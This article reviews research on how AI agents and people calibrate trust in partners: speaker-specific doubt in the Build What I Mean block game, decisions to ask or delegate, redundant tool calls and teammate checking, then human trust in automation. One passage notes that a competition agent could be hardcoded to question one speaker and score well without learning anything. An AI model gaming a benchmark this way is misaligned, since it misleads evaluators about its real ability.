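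|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 3.36 | 2.75 | 0.61 | 3.91 | 3.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.92 | 2.62 | 0.29 | 3.85 | 3.85 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.35 | 3.24 | 0.11 | 3.93 | 3.92 |

All three models were less confident about the literal speaker's omissions, but the difference was much larger for GPT than for Claude. Claude's difference was just large enough to be statistically significant (p = 0.028), though Bila and colleagues still describe Claude as insensitive to the speaker. The regression doesn't account for some sessions differing more than others, so it may overstate the certainty of this small effect.

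None of the models rated fully specified instructions differently depending on the speaker. The margin of error is about 0.04 points. If a model had taken one point off just one in ten of the literal speaker's fully specified instructions, its average would have dropped by 0.1, and the experiment would very probably have detected that. As with the human builders, the experiment would have missed any doubt too small to change a rating.

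The table also shows that all three models doubted the pragmatic speaker's omissions, even though the missing details always matched the ones just mentioned. GPT rated these omissions 0.55 points lower than the same speaker's complete instructions, and rated the literal speaker's omissions another 0.61 points lower. The corresponding figures are 0.57 and 0.11 for Claude, and 0.94 and 0.29 for Gemini. Claude and Gemini therefore mostly doubted omissions regardless of the speaker, while about half of GPT's doubt depended on who the speaker was.

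### Guessing, and what happened when the speaker changed

The models usually made the inference despite lower confidence. With the pragmatic speaker, GPT chose the expected colour or height 98 percent of the time, Claude 92.4 percent and Gemini 88.8 percent. Bila and colleagues take this as evidence that the models make the inference without examples. However, these averages cover the speaker's whole turn, and feedback confirmed the inference throughout, so they may also reflect some learning.

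GPT changed most during a session. With the literal speaker, it became steadily less confident and guessed other colours and heights more often. When the pragmatic speaker replaced the literal speaker, it quickly returned to making the usual inference with high confidence. Claude answered in much the same way with both speakers.

Gemini guessed often with the literal speaker and still did so to some extent after the pragmatic speaker took over. These later guesses were bound to be wrong, because the pragmatic speaker only left out details that matched. Bila and colleagues call such heavy carry-over atypical of people. The human builders described earlier were also less confident about the second partner's omissions if they had started with the literal speaker, but they mostly kept building what the usual inference suggested, while Gemini sometimes built something else.

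The literal speaker's errors were still in Gemini's context because they were part of the same conversation. Starting a new conversation would have prevented the carry-over, but it would also have removed all the information about the first speaker. To treat the two speakers separately, a model has to keep the information about both and apply it only to the speaker it concerns.

Claude mostly guessed heights, while GPT and Gemini guessed both heights and colours. As with the human builders, guessing a different height with the literal speaker doesn't lower the average chance of success, but guessing a different colour halves it.

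### How the models explained the difference

At the end of a session, Bila and colleagues asked the model to compare the styles of the pragmatic speaker, called Pia, and the literal speaker, called Lisa. All three models described Pia's instructions as easier to follow, but their explanations were mostly wrong. In the published examples, Gemini calls Pia's instructions "more complete" and GPT calls them "more explicit", but both speakers had left out a detail in 12 of their 20 instructions.

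Gemini's comment also contains a better explanation. It described following Lisa as "like a guessing game at times" and following Pia as "more like a puzzle of careful interpretation". This matches how the speakers differed, since Pia's meaning could be worked out from her clues but Lisa's couldn't. Claude came closest to stating the cause directly when it wrote that Lisa sometimes "assumed I would infer colors or stack heights from context", which had led to misunderstandings. It also noted that both speakers left out numbers. Yet Claude's confidence ratings distinguished between the speakers least, and GPT's did so most.

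GPT's and Gemini's explanations can't account for their ratings. If Lisa only left things out more often, a model would give low ratings to more of her instructions but have no reason to rate each omission lower than one of Pia's. GPT rated Lisa's omissions 0.61 points lower on average. Something about how her omissions had turned out must have affected its ratings, but GPT didn't mention it in its comment.

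Gemini's judgement can be read more charitably. When Pia leaves out a colour, the builder can tell what it is, so in a sense her instruction does contain it. A listener who judges speakers by how much they convey could fairly call Pia's instructions more complete. People also seem to form a general impression of how informative a speaker is, as *A model of rational interlocutors* concludes from the experiments by Pogue and colleagues. This could explain why Gemini called Pia's instructions "more complete", but its claim that they are "more explicit" is false.

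The question may have contributed to the mistake because it was about style. A model might answer differently if asked which instructor's omissions it could safely fill in.

Whether these models have separated pragmatic unreliability from general incompetence therefore depends on the purpose of the distinction. If the purpose is only to decide which parts of a message to doubt, GPT has done well so far. Its confidence fell when Lisa omitted details and stayed the same when her instructions were complete. It could do this without a correct explanation. But no test included a speaker who got stated details wrong, so we don't know whether the models would have treated general incompetence differently. A direct test would add such a speaker and compare both the ratings and the explanations.

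A wrong explanation matters more if someone else relies on it. Suppose GPT writes in a note to another model that Lisa omits details more often than Pia. Advising Lisa to include more detail would still help, since complete instructions leave nothing to infer. But the note wouldn't warn the second model that Lisa's next omission is riskier than Pia's, even though GPT's own ratings reflected that.

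### When a question is worth its price

In Build What I Mean, the models no longer rated their confidence. They earned 10 points for a correct structure and lost 10 for a wrong one. Before building, they could give up 5 points to ask one question, which another language model, GPT-4o mini, answered briefly and correctly (for example, "3 blocks"). Bila and colleagues added the 5-point penalty because models in a pilot without it had asked about almost every omission, which made it impossible to tell real uncertainty from a habit of always asking.

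Suppose the builder has a probability p of filling in the missing detail correctly without help. Building straight away then earns an average of

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

A question removes the uncertainty, so a builder who makes no other mistakes earns 10 − 5 = 5 points. Asking is better when 20p − 10 is less than 5, that is, when p is below 0.75.

The two speakers fall on opposite sides of this threshold. The pragmatic speaker's missing details always match the ones just mentioned, so p is 1 and asking a question wastes 5 points. With the literal speaker, p is a third, so building without asking loses an average of 3.3 points, while asking earns 5.

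A builder who correctly follows the two speakers' 16 fully specified instructions earns 160 points. The pragmatic speaker's 12 underspecified instructions add 120 points if the builder asks no questions and 60 if it asks about each one. The literal speaker's 12 underspecified instructions add 60 points if the builder asks about each one. If it doesn't ask, it gets four right and eight wrong and loses 40 points. Asking only the literal speaker therefore scores 160 + 120 + 60 = 340, compared with 280 for always asking and 240 for never asking.

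A builder who can't tell the speakers apart should always ask, because across both speakers the expected detail is right in 16 of the 24 (two thirds) underspecified instructions, which is below the threshold. But if the penalty for a question were more than about 6.7 points, never asking would beat always asking. Asking only the literal speaker would still beat both, up to a penalty of about 13.3 points. Bila and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed penalty is artificial, because the burden of asking a question varies in real work.

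The score of 340 assumes that the builder knows from the start which speaker is which, but having to learn this needn't lower the score much. Suppose a builder initially expects a partner's omissions to be safe six times out of seven, represented by the Beta(6,1) distribution from the probability model. One misleading omission lowers the estimate to 6/8, exactly the threshold, and a second lowers it to 6/9, so the builder starts asking. The builder loses 15 points on each of these two errors compared with asking. If they come first, the builder's score should be around 310, well above the score for always asking.

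### What the models asked and how they scored

Bila and colleagues report each model's accuracy and the average number of questions it asked each speaker. The models' scores in the table follow from those figures and the scoring rules. The first three rows show a builder that makes mistakes only when an omission misleads it.

| Builder | Questions to pragmatic speaker | Questions to literal speaker | Correct structures | Score per session |
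|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks only the literal speaker | 0 | 12 | 100% | 340 |
| Asks about every omission | 12 | 12 | 100% | 280 |
| Never asks | 0 | 0 | 80% | 240 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% | 225 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% | 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% | 166 |

All three models scored lower than a careful builder who never asks questions. Gemini scored lowest, although it built five more structures correctly per session than GPT. Those structures earned it 100 more points, but it lost about 118 more points for asking questions. With the same behaviour, it would have outscored GPT if the penalty per question had been less than about 4.3 points.

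Gemini asked about almost every omission, which is the right policy for a builder who can't tell the speakers apart. It still got nearly six structures wrong per session, although the answers should have brought its accuracy close to 100 percent. Most of these errors must have had a cause other than the omissions, such as misplaced blocks.

GPT asked almost no questions, which limited its accuracy to about 80 percent because 8 of the 40 instructions were misleading. Its actual accuracy was lower, so it must also have made building errors or guessed poorly. A builder that made no errors would have gained about 100 points per session by asking about everything the literal speaker left out.

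The models could stop questioning the pragmatic speaker without lowering their average score, even allowing for their own mistakes. In the version with confidence ratings, Gemini correctly filled in 88.8 percent of that speaker's omissions without help. At that rate, building straight away would earn an average of 7.8 points, compared with at most 5 for asking.

The content of the questions is more encouraging. All but four of the 168 questions concerned an omitted colour or number. The other four were about where to put blocks in relatively difficult structures. The models asked for missing information and didn't ask speakers to confirm details they had already stated. When GPT asked about a stack of unstated height, it included its own inference that the stack might be "4 blocks tall like the green stack".

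Each model must have played only four sessions, because the averages in the table add up to 42 questions per session across the three models and the total was 168. The accuracy figures fit this, since they correspond to 117, 137 and 143 correct structures out of 160. The counts also imply that GPT asked just one question, but Bila and colleagues print two GPT questions as examples, so at least one may come from another run.

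Four sessions are enough to show that GPT and Gemini behave very differently, since one asked a single question and the other asked 95. But they are too few to support Bila and colleagues' conclusion that Claude ignores who is speaking. Claude asked the pragmatic speaker 34 questions and the literal speaker 38. If all of these were about omissions, it questioned 71 percent of the pragmatic speaker's omissions and 79 percent of the literal speaker's. That gap of 8 percentage points could easily be due to chance, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −9 to 26 points.

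Across all the human builders, the gap was also 8 points, and it was about 16 among those who asked at least one question. Claude may therefore have ignored the speaker, or it may have been as sensitive to the speaker as people were. The comparison is loose because people faced no penalty for asking questions and knew that nobody would answer them. Their questions reflect doubt, while the models' questions also reflect a decision about whether an answer was worth the penalty.

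### Why doubt did not lead to better questions

Bila and colleagues conclude that the models' confidence ratings often reflect a speaker's unreliability, but that the models fail to use this when they act. This describes GPT best. Its ratings differed most between the speakers, yet it asked the literal speaker no questions in four sessions. Claude's ratings barely depended on the speaker, so its similar treatment of both speakers is unsurprising.

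Gemini's behaviour may also be more consistent than it looks. It may ask a question whenever its confidence falls below a certain level. If its confidence was below that level for both speakers, it would question both equally often even though it doubted one more than the other. This is plausible because its average rating for the pragmatic speaker's omissions was only 2.92, the lowest of the three models. Gemini's mistake would then be that it didn't learn to trust the pragmatic speaker enough.

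The models also seem to start asking at different levels of doubt. Claude and GPT gave the pragmatic speaker's omissions almost the same average confidence rating, 3.35 and 3.36, but in Build What I Mean, Claude asked about roughly seven in ten of them and GPT about one in 48. What one model does at a given confidence rating is therefore a poor guide to what another will do at the same rating.

Even GPT's case has more than one explanation. A rating of 3 doesn't correspond to a fixed probability. If GPT's 3 means 80 percent confidence, building without asking is the right decision by its own estimate. The problem would then be overconfidence, since the literal speaker's expected detail was right only a third of the time. Asking models for a percentage would help distinguish a model that overestimates its chances from one that correctly estimates that they are low and still doesn't ask.

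Another difficulty is that the ratings and the questions come from separate sessions. Rating its confidence after every structure may have made GPT focus more on each speaker's reliability, and nothing in Build What I Mean prompted it to do that. Researchers could check this by letting a model both rate its confidence and ask a question about the same instruction.

The wording of the prompt may also have contributed. It included the sentence "Only one question is allowed", which could mean one per instruction or one per game. Gemini and Claude evidently took it to mean one per instruction. A model that took it to mean one per game would have had a reason to save its question, although GPT usually didn't ask even one.

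### Later tests of the game

All three models date from 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of these newer models, but Build What I Mean became one of the tasks in AgentX–AgentBeats, an open competition for AI agents with public leaderboards. Teams could use it in the final round, whose deadline was 24 May 2026 (Berkeley RDI, *Agentic AI Weekly*, 2026).

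Competition scores would need careful interpretation because they depend on the instructions and software a team builds around a model as well as on the model itself. A team that knows how the game works could also program its agent to question Lisa about every omission and never question Pia. If it built flawlessly, this agent would score 340 without learning anything about either speaker. The rules for the final round discouraged such shortcuts and called for agents that work across different tasks "without benchmark-specific hardcoding". Changing the speakers' names and habits between sessions would make a fixed rule less likely to succeed.

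## Whether AI agents choose the right amount of checking and delegation

In Build What I Mean, a builder should ask a question whenever the chance of filling in the missing detail correctly is below 75 percent. This rule considers only the current structure, which is enough because the feedback reveals the detail whether or not the builder asked. In most shared work, how an agent handles a partner's contribution also affects what it learns about the partner. Two agents with the same correct belief about a partner may therefore have good reasons to act differently, because failure would be worse for one of them or because one has more work ahead where it can use what it learns.

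### Working out the best action

The value of information is how much knowing something lowers the expected loss from later decisions. *ToolGate* (2026), a paper on when AI agents should use tools, credits Howard (1966) with the resulting rule that an agent should seek evidence only if the expected gain is greater than the cost.

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) gives an example with three jobs. The first and last are of type X and the second is of type Y. For each job, the agent can delegate to a partner or use a backup that always succeeds, but it learns nothing about the partner if it uses the backup. Delegating loses no points unless the partner fails, in which case the agent loses 4, 8 and 12 points on the three jobs respectively. Using the backup loses 1.8, 2.6 and 3.5 points. The partner has a 70 percent chance of being good at each type of job, independently of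 the other type. It succeeds 90 percent of the time at a type it is good at and 30 percent of the time at a type it is bad at. After the first job, there is a 40 percent chance that a software change resets the partner's skill at X, leaving it equally likely to be good or bad at that type.

The partner completes the first job with a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 72 percent. Delegating it therefore loses 0.28 × 4 = 1.12 points on average, which is already less than using the backup would lose. The result also helps the agent decide whether to delegate the last job. If the partner succeeds at the first job, it has a 73.5 percent chance of completing the last one, so delegating loses 3.18 points on average, compared with 3.5 for the backup. If the partner fails, that chance is only 51 percent and delegating loses 5.88 points on average, so the agent should use the backup.

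An agent that used the backup for the first job would have to decide about the last one without this evidence, and would do best to use the backup again and lose 3.5 points. With the evidence, the expected loss on the last job is 0.72 × 3.18 + 0.28 × 3.5, or about 3.27 points, so the information is worth about 0.23 points. If using the backup for the last job lost 6 points instead, the information would be worth nothing, because delegating would have the lower expected loss whatever the first result was, even though that result would change the agent's opinion of the partner just as much.

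Chu and Huang calculate the best action in every scenario with the same two equations:

Q_t(h, a) = E[cost now | h, a] + Σ_o P(o | h, a) × V_{t+1}(h, a, o)

V_t(h) = the smallest Q_t(h, a) among the available actions

Here h is everything the agent has seen so far, a is an action and o is what the agent might observe next. Q is the expected total cost of taking that action now and making the best choices afterwards. V is the cost of the best action and is zero after the last round, so the calculation starts with the last decision and works backwards. In the example, delegating the first job has an expected total cost of 1.12 + 2.24 + 3.27 = 6.63, where 2.24 is the cost of delegating the Y job. If the agent starts with the backup, the expected total cost is 1.8 + 2.24 + 3.5 = 7.54.

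### How seven models did

Chu and Huang wrote 324 scenarios of this kind, each with three decisions, covering 23 kinds of collaboration. The prompts state how likely partners are to succeed, what each action costs and what feedback it brings. A choice is correct only if no other action has a lower expected cost. They also wrote 36 pairs of histories that differ in the evidence about the partner or in the rules behind it. The best action changes in 31 of these pairs and stays the same in the other five.

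| Model | All three decisions correct | Changed or kept its action as it should (of 36 pairs) | Chose the best action both times (of 36 pairs) | Needless tests (of 32) | Worthwhile tests skipped (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 36 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 36 | 35 | 26 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 36 | 34 | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 33 | 29 | 13 | 4 |
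| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 36 | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 35 | 30 | 21 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 32 | 29 | 14 | 5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol made almost no mistakes, so current models can choose the right amount of checking and delegation when the prompt gives them the rules. Qwen came last partly because of formatting. A scenario ended as soon as a model gave an answer that the scoring program couldn't read, which happened in at least 49 of Qwen's 141 failed scenarios and at least 41 of DeepSeek's 72. Claude Haiku 4.5's decisions had the highest average cost relative to the range of costs available.

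### Reacting to evidence and choosing the best action

Most of the models changed their action when the evidence warranted it, but some switched to the wrong one. In one pair of histories, a partner has finished a job under a default contract, and the work either passes or fails a quality check. For the remaining jobs, the agent can keep the default contract, pay more for a performance contract that may encourage extra effort, pay for an audit, or buy a contract that guarantees the result. The default contract is best if the work passed, and the performance contract is best if it failed.

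Gemini and Sonnet chose the performance contract after a pass and the guarantee after a failure. They were right to choose more protection after the failure, but they chose too much both times. A test that only checked whether they became more careful would not have detected the excess. For the same reason, the falling confidence in the literal speaker's omissions shows that people and models respond to evidence, but not that they doubt the omissions by the right amount.

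One of the five pairs in which the best action stays the same resembles selective discounting. It uses the three jobs described above. The partner succeeds at the first X job and then either succeeds or fails at Y, and the agent has to decide whether to delegate the last X job. It should do so in both cases, because Y is irrelevant. Five models handled all five pairs correctly, and Haiku and Qwen each handled four. But the agent can read in the prompt that X and Y are independent, whereas a builder has to find out whether a partner with bad omissions also makes bad explicit statements.

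### Tests that cost more than they save

In 74 scenarios, the agent could test one of two contributors before the work began, knowing that one particular contributor might be replaced later. Testing was worthwhile in 42 of these scenarios and wasteful in 32.

In one of the wasteful cases, an archive team can pay 0.30 points to test a junior source, but the result would lower the expected cost of later decisions by 0.046. Testing therefore raises the expected total cost from 10.009 to 10.262. Every model except Sol bought the test. Across the 32 scenarios, the models bought 108 needless tests, 107 of them on the contributor who was certain to stay. This preference makes some sense, since a finding about someone who may soon leave can quickly become useless. But 61 of the 108 tests would have had no expected benefit even if they had been free.

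These mistakes can be small. The archive test adds about 2.5 percent to the expected cost, and an agent unsure whether its description of its partner was accurate might reasonably accept that increase to find out. Haiku's choices are harder to defend this way, because it chose 21 needless tests but skipped eight worthwhile ones.

Agents also make unnecessary calls to real tools. In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), four of seven models made redundant web searches and did worse as a result. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) suggests that models often have the information to avoid such calls. Researchers trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether it needed a tool. Using the classifier to decide when to call tools reduced unnecessary calls while keeping the agent accurate on hard tasks. Instructions in the prompt gave only limited control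 over tool use.

### Learning about a partner through ordinary work

An agent can also learn about its partners by assigning work so that it can see who did well. In one of Chu and Huang's scenarios, two advisers each suggest a shipping route. Reserving both routes has an expected cost of 1.837 points in the first round, slightly less than the 1.860 for relying on one adviser. But an agent that reserves both learns only whether at least one route worked, while one that relies on a single adviser learns whether that adviser was right. Over all three rounds, relying on one adviser costs 8.68 points and starting with both costs 9.28.

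In 15 scenarios like this, the cheapest first step was not the best one. Sol chose the better long-term action in all 15, Luna and Gemini in 12 each, DeepSeek in nine, Qwen in three, Sonnet in one and Haiku in none.

Sonnet did much better when the prompt offered the information as an audit. Seven of these scenarios had a counterpart in which the agent could pay for an explicit check. Sonnet made the best first choice in all seven counterparts but in none of the originals, while Qwen did so in all seven counterparts and one original. The sample is small, and the counterparts also differ from the originals in when feedback arrives and which actions are available. Still, the results suggest that some models recognise a chance to learn mainly when the prompt labels it as one.

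The same problem could arise with a partner who leaves out details. A builder who makes the partner state every colour avoids mistakes, but never learns whether it could safely guess the colours this partner leaves out.

Helping a partner improve requires similar foresight. In an assembly task, support would raise one contributor's chance of success from 69 to about 85 percent and the other's from 55 to 77.5 percent. Sonnet helped the second contributor, who would improve more. Helping the first would have been better because of how the later jobs used each contribution. The expected total loss would have been 12.4 points instead of 14.3.

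### When the agent already knows the odds

A model might choose badly because it has miscalculated how reliable its partner is. To test this, Chu and Huang repeated 24 scenarios and gave the models the correct probabilities at every step. They could compare 396 pairs of decisions across the seven models where both runs had the same history and a readable answer. When given the probabilities, the models corrected 18 wrong decisions but made 10 new errors. Luna made four of the corrections and three of the new errors, while Haiku made six of the corrections and five of the new errors.

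Chu and Huang conclude that the probabilities introduce new errors as well as fixing old ones. But they ran each version only once, and a model may answer the same prompt differently on a second try, so some of the changes in both directions may be chance. Running the original prompts twice would show how many chance changes to expect. Qwen got all three decisions right in 20 of the 24 scenarios with the probabilities, up from 12 without them, but most of that gain apparently came from giving readable answers, since only two of the 39 comparable decisions improved.

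*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence of a gap between judgement and action. The researchers gave agents eight actions to answer a question using a search tool, then made the tool return irrelevant paragraphs. On a separate copy of the conversation, they asked the agents whether each result was useful. The agents correctly called the failing tool's results useless 97 to 100 percent of the time, but mostly kept searching. After judging five results in a row useless, five of the seven agents went on to answer at most 7 percent of the questions.

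Stopping to answer at that point would often have produced a correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions. When the researchers forced it to answer, it got 114 of them right, but when it was free to choose, it answered only one.

The agents might have believed that more searching would help, so Zhang and colleagues also asked them to estimate their chances of success if they continued and if they answered immediately. At 595 points, the small model Llama-3.1-8B estimated better odds for answering immediately, but it answered at only 32 of them. Writing a stopping rule into the prompt worked partly at best, but when the surrounding software enforced the rule, every model succeeded more often with the failing tool. Most of these agents used small models, and the more capable Claude Sonnet 5 partly stopped on its own. Still, the results make it more plausible that GPT-5.1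 could doubt the literal speaker's omissions but fail to act on that doubt.

Models can also misjudge a source and then only partly use their own judgement. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them what a named news site had supposedly said. The site's reliability had almost no effect on how far the models moved from their first answers. When the models rated the site first, their ratings correlated at 0.41 with an established measure of reliability. The size of their revisions correlated at only 0.46 with their own ratings. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models moved towards a source's hints even when the prompt said the source was right 0 percent of the time.

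### Learning from a track record alone

Outside such experiments, an agent usually has no list of its partner's error rates. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could learn these rates from feedback. An agent had to pass each of 50 arithmetic questions to one of two peers, one right 60 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. Before each choice, the prompt listed how often the agent had asked each peer and how often that peer had been right. The prompt also included a reminder that a peer with few attempts might deserve another try.

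GPT-4, GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-7B tended to settle on one peer within the first few rounds and stay with it, even if it was the worse one, though GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two. These mistakes did little harm, since always choosing the worse peer loses only five correct answers on average. The better peer is also hard to identify, because even after 25 questions to each, the worse one would look at least as good more than a quarter of the time. Qwen's behaviour was harder to excuse when one peer was right 10 percent of the time and the other 50 percent, because it often gave nearly every question to the worse one.

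The researchers then gave Qwen a standard formula that adds a bonus to the success rate of any peer the agent has rarely tried:

score = success rate so far + √(log(round) / number of times asked)

When one peer was right 60 percent of the time and the other 40 percent, Qwen ended up favouring the worse one in half of the runs. The formula reduced this to 23 percent, and a calculator that worked out the scores reduced it to zero. Qwen could use the scores but was unreliable at calculating them. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) similarly adds a memory that estimates how reliable a source is in a given context. Such a memory could in principle keep separate records for a partner's omissions and explicit statements.

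Giving up on a partner early also makes spillover harder to correct. An agent that drops the partner after two bad omissions never receives the complete, correct messages that would be evidence that the partner isn't generally incompetent.

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, found that small models barely used their peers' track records, even when those were perfectly consistent. They showed models with about 3 billion parameters five rounds in which one peer was always right and the other always wrong. The models also saw both peers' current answers and were trained to combine them. The researchers then swapped the peers' roles, so a model that relied on the record would follow the wrong peer. Accuracy usually changed little. For example, one model's accuracy on maths problems fell from 86.5 to 81.1 percent when the peers showed their reasoning.

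The models may have been right to judge the reasoning they were shown, but they didn't judge it independently. When both peers were wrong, the same model's accuracy fell to 48.7 percent. It relied on its peers with little regard for which of them had been reliable. In tests on untrained models, Zhou and colleagues got better results by having the model summarise the record before it saw the current question.

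### From failed jobs to missing details

These experiments mostly treat a partner's contribution as a single success or failure. A partner who leaves out colours but states numbers correctly has two success rates, and the agent has to discover that they differ. Chu and Huang's scenarios often involve two contributions with separate success rates, so the calculation would work if one represented the partner's explicit statements and the other what the partner leaves out. But Chu and Huang identify the separate contributions in their prompts, so the benchmark tests only how an agent uses that information.

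Only 13 of the 324 scenarios are about shared understanding and repairing communication. In one type, the agent can use local terminology, explain it to one of its two partners, or use explicit descriptions with both. The agent is the speaker here and has to judge what each partner will understand, whereas the builder has to interpret someone else's message. Chu and Huang include the category in a chart of accuracy but don't analyse it separately. Each model makes only 39 decisions in this category, so two extra mistakes would lower its score by about 5 percentage points.

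Delegating also creates new messages that can leave things out. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) found that handing tasks to other agents didn't consistently improve accuracy. When a task depended on information more recent than the coordinating model's training data, delegating could greatly reduce accuracy, but the same model did much better when it used the tools directly. The researchers conclude that agents need to exchange information effectively and make good decisions about when to delegate.

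### How agents check a teammate who has failed

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measures reliance, which it calls trust, by how rarely an agent pays to check a teammate. In its game, four agents each have an arithmetic puzzle, and they escape only if one of them submits the correct answers to all four. An agent can see who has endorsed an answer to a teammate's puzzle but not the answer itself. It can pay one coin to see the puzzle and solve it. An agent that submits a wrong answer dies, and if no agent submits anything, the game eliminates one at random.

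Three of the agents use the model under test, and the fourth, D, follows a script that determines when its answer is wrong. Chen compares agents that remember earlier games with agents that don't, so that a model's general caution doesn't count as distrust of D.

| Model | Checks per game: no memory | D always right | D wrong in game 1 | Share of checks on D: no memory | D always right | D wrong in game 1 |
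|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 | 24% | 12% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 | 24% | 24% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 | 7% | 14% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 | 3% | 0% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 | 14% | 6% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 | 26% | 24% | 22% |

When D was always right, the four larger models made about 60 to 85 percent fewer checks than they did without memory. GPT-5.4 mini cut back less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly cut back at all. After a failure in the first game, Opus, GPT-5.1 and Gemini Pro cut back less than when D was always right, even though D was right in the next ten games.

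Chen concludes that after a failure, GPT-5.1 and Gemini Pro concentrate their checks on the teammate who failed, while Opus and Sonnet check the whole team more. But in total, Sonnet made no more checks after the early failure than it did with a D who never failed. When D failed twice in the middle of the run, Sonnet's checks rose from 2.20 to 2.87 per game, and most of the increase was aimed at D. Gemini Pro aimed a larger share of its checks at D after the early failure, but it also made more checks on teammates who had done nothing wrong. Multiplying the averages gives about 2.0 of these checks per game, compared with 0.6 when D was always right. For Opus, they rose only from about 1.2 to 1.6.

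Checking innocent teammates can be reasonable here, because agents are never told that D was wrong and have to infer it from conflicting endorsements or from the death of someone who submitted a wrong answer. The doubt spreads between partners, as in carry-over. The game can't measure spillover within one partner's messages, because D gives only one answer per game.

Two failures in a row had a more lasting effect than two failures further apart. When D failed in games 1 and 2, Sonnet aimed 57 percent of its checks at D in the games where D was right. When D failed in games 1 and 5, the share was 24 percent, the same as without memory. For Opus, the shares were 53 and 37 percent. The order of a speaker's errors makes no difference in the earlier probability model, so these agents were doing something other than counting. Chen suggests that an agent is more likely to turn two failures in a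 row into a simple story, such as "D is unreliable", in the summary it carries from game to game. Each schedule had only ten runs, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

Checking more didn't make agents safer. Across the conditions in which D sometimes failed, Gemini 2.5 Flash made 5.61 checks per game and survived 44 percent of the time, while GPT-5.1 made 1.87 and survived 84 percent of the time. In 99 percent of the deaths among Flash's agents, the cause was that nobody had submitted an answer. Flash would have done better in a game with no penalty for waiting, and Chen limits the conclusion about checking to this game's payoffs.

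### Telling a biased speaker from a careless one

All of these partners fail by accident. When a partner has something to gain from misleading the agent, the agent has to consider what that partner wants it to believe. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models account for such motives.

In one experiment, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated quantities in pictures and then saw another player's number. Like people, the models revised their estimates less when the other player had offered the number as advice than when they had supposedly spied on that player's real answer. The other player also influenced the models more when they shared a reward with that player than when they were competing.

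In the next experiment, people with different relationships to the listener recommended products and earned between $0 and $1,000 for doing so. The researchers compared the models' opinions with a formula that weighs how much the speaker cares about the listener against what the speaker stands to gain, using each model's own ratings of both. The average correlation was between 0.79 and 0.91 for four leading models of the time, and lower, at 0.71, 0.72 and 0.33, for three models designed to reason at length.

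The correlations fell to between −0.01 and 0.19 with 300 real sponsorship messages from YouTube videos. Adding a sentence that asked the models to consider the speaker's intentions and incentives raised the correlations to between 0.03 and 0.31. Wu and colleagues found better results for shorter messages and suggest that other details distract the models. Another likely reason is that the speakers' motives varied less, because every speaker had a sponsorship deal to promote the product. Less variation in motives lowers the correlation even if a model takes motives into account just as much.

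Psychologists distinguish between alertness to a speaker's motives and alertness to their competence, and Wu and colleagues tested only the first. The models knew how much each recommender would earn, so they didn't have to decide whether a bad recommendation came from greed or ignorance. The builder does have to make that kind of judgment about a partner whose omissions mislead. Researchers could test this by giving an agent two partners who are wrong equally often, one at random and the other only when the mistake benefits that partner. They could then see whether the agent trusts the second partner when that partner has nothing to gain.

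## How repeated errors by machines change people's trust

The human builders doubted one partner's omissions but kept trusting that partner's complete instructions. Psychologists have studied a similar question with machines, often using simulated factories where one piece of equipment keeps making errors. In one of the most cited of these studies, *Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996), people ran a simulated dairy that pasteurized milk. They could control its pump by hand or leave it on automatic. The researchers gave the pump different faults and asked the operators how much they trusted it.

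### A pump that is always 10 percent off

Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the dairy to repeat the experiment with twelve Japanese students. When an operator requested a flow rate, the pump delivered exactly that rate, always 10 percent more, or a rate that was off by a random amount, typically about 2 percent. The flow display could also be exact, 10 percent too high, or randomly wrong. Every student worked with all nine combinations.

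A display that shows the wrong number is the closest case here to a partner who communicates badly, because the pump itself may be doing exactly what the operator set it to do.

An operator who knows that a pump always delivers 10 percent more than requested can correct for this constant error by requesting 18.2 litres per second to get 20. The operator can't correct for the random error in advance, but it rarely exceeds 1 litre per second at that flow. The constant error therefore does more damage until the operator works out the rule and adjusts for it, which eliminates the damage.

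To correct a regular error, an operator needs to know which part of the machine causes it, as well as its size. Suppose an operator requests 20 and the display reads 22. Either the pump is moving too much milk, and the operator should request less, or the display reads too high, and the operator should leave the setting alone. The screen looks the same in both cases, so the operator needs other evidence, such as how quickly the milk tank is emptying.

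According to Lee, Muir and Moray found that operators' trust in a dairy's pump grew with experience when the pump was exact or made a constant error, but not when its errors were random. Muir and Moray also found that any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even if it didn't affect the dairy's output, so predictable errors still harmed trust. But operators could apparently get used to an error they could anticipate.

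Lee's results were different. The averages below come from the nine students who kept the dairy running throughout. Trust is on a scale from 0 to 100, and the score is the percentage of milk they successfully processed.

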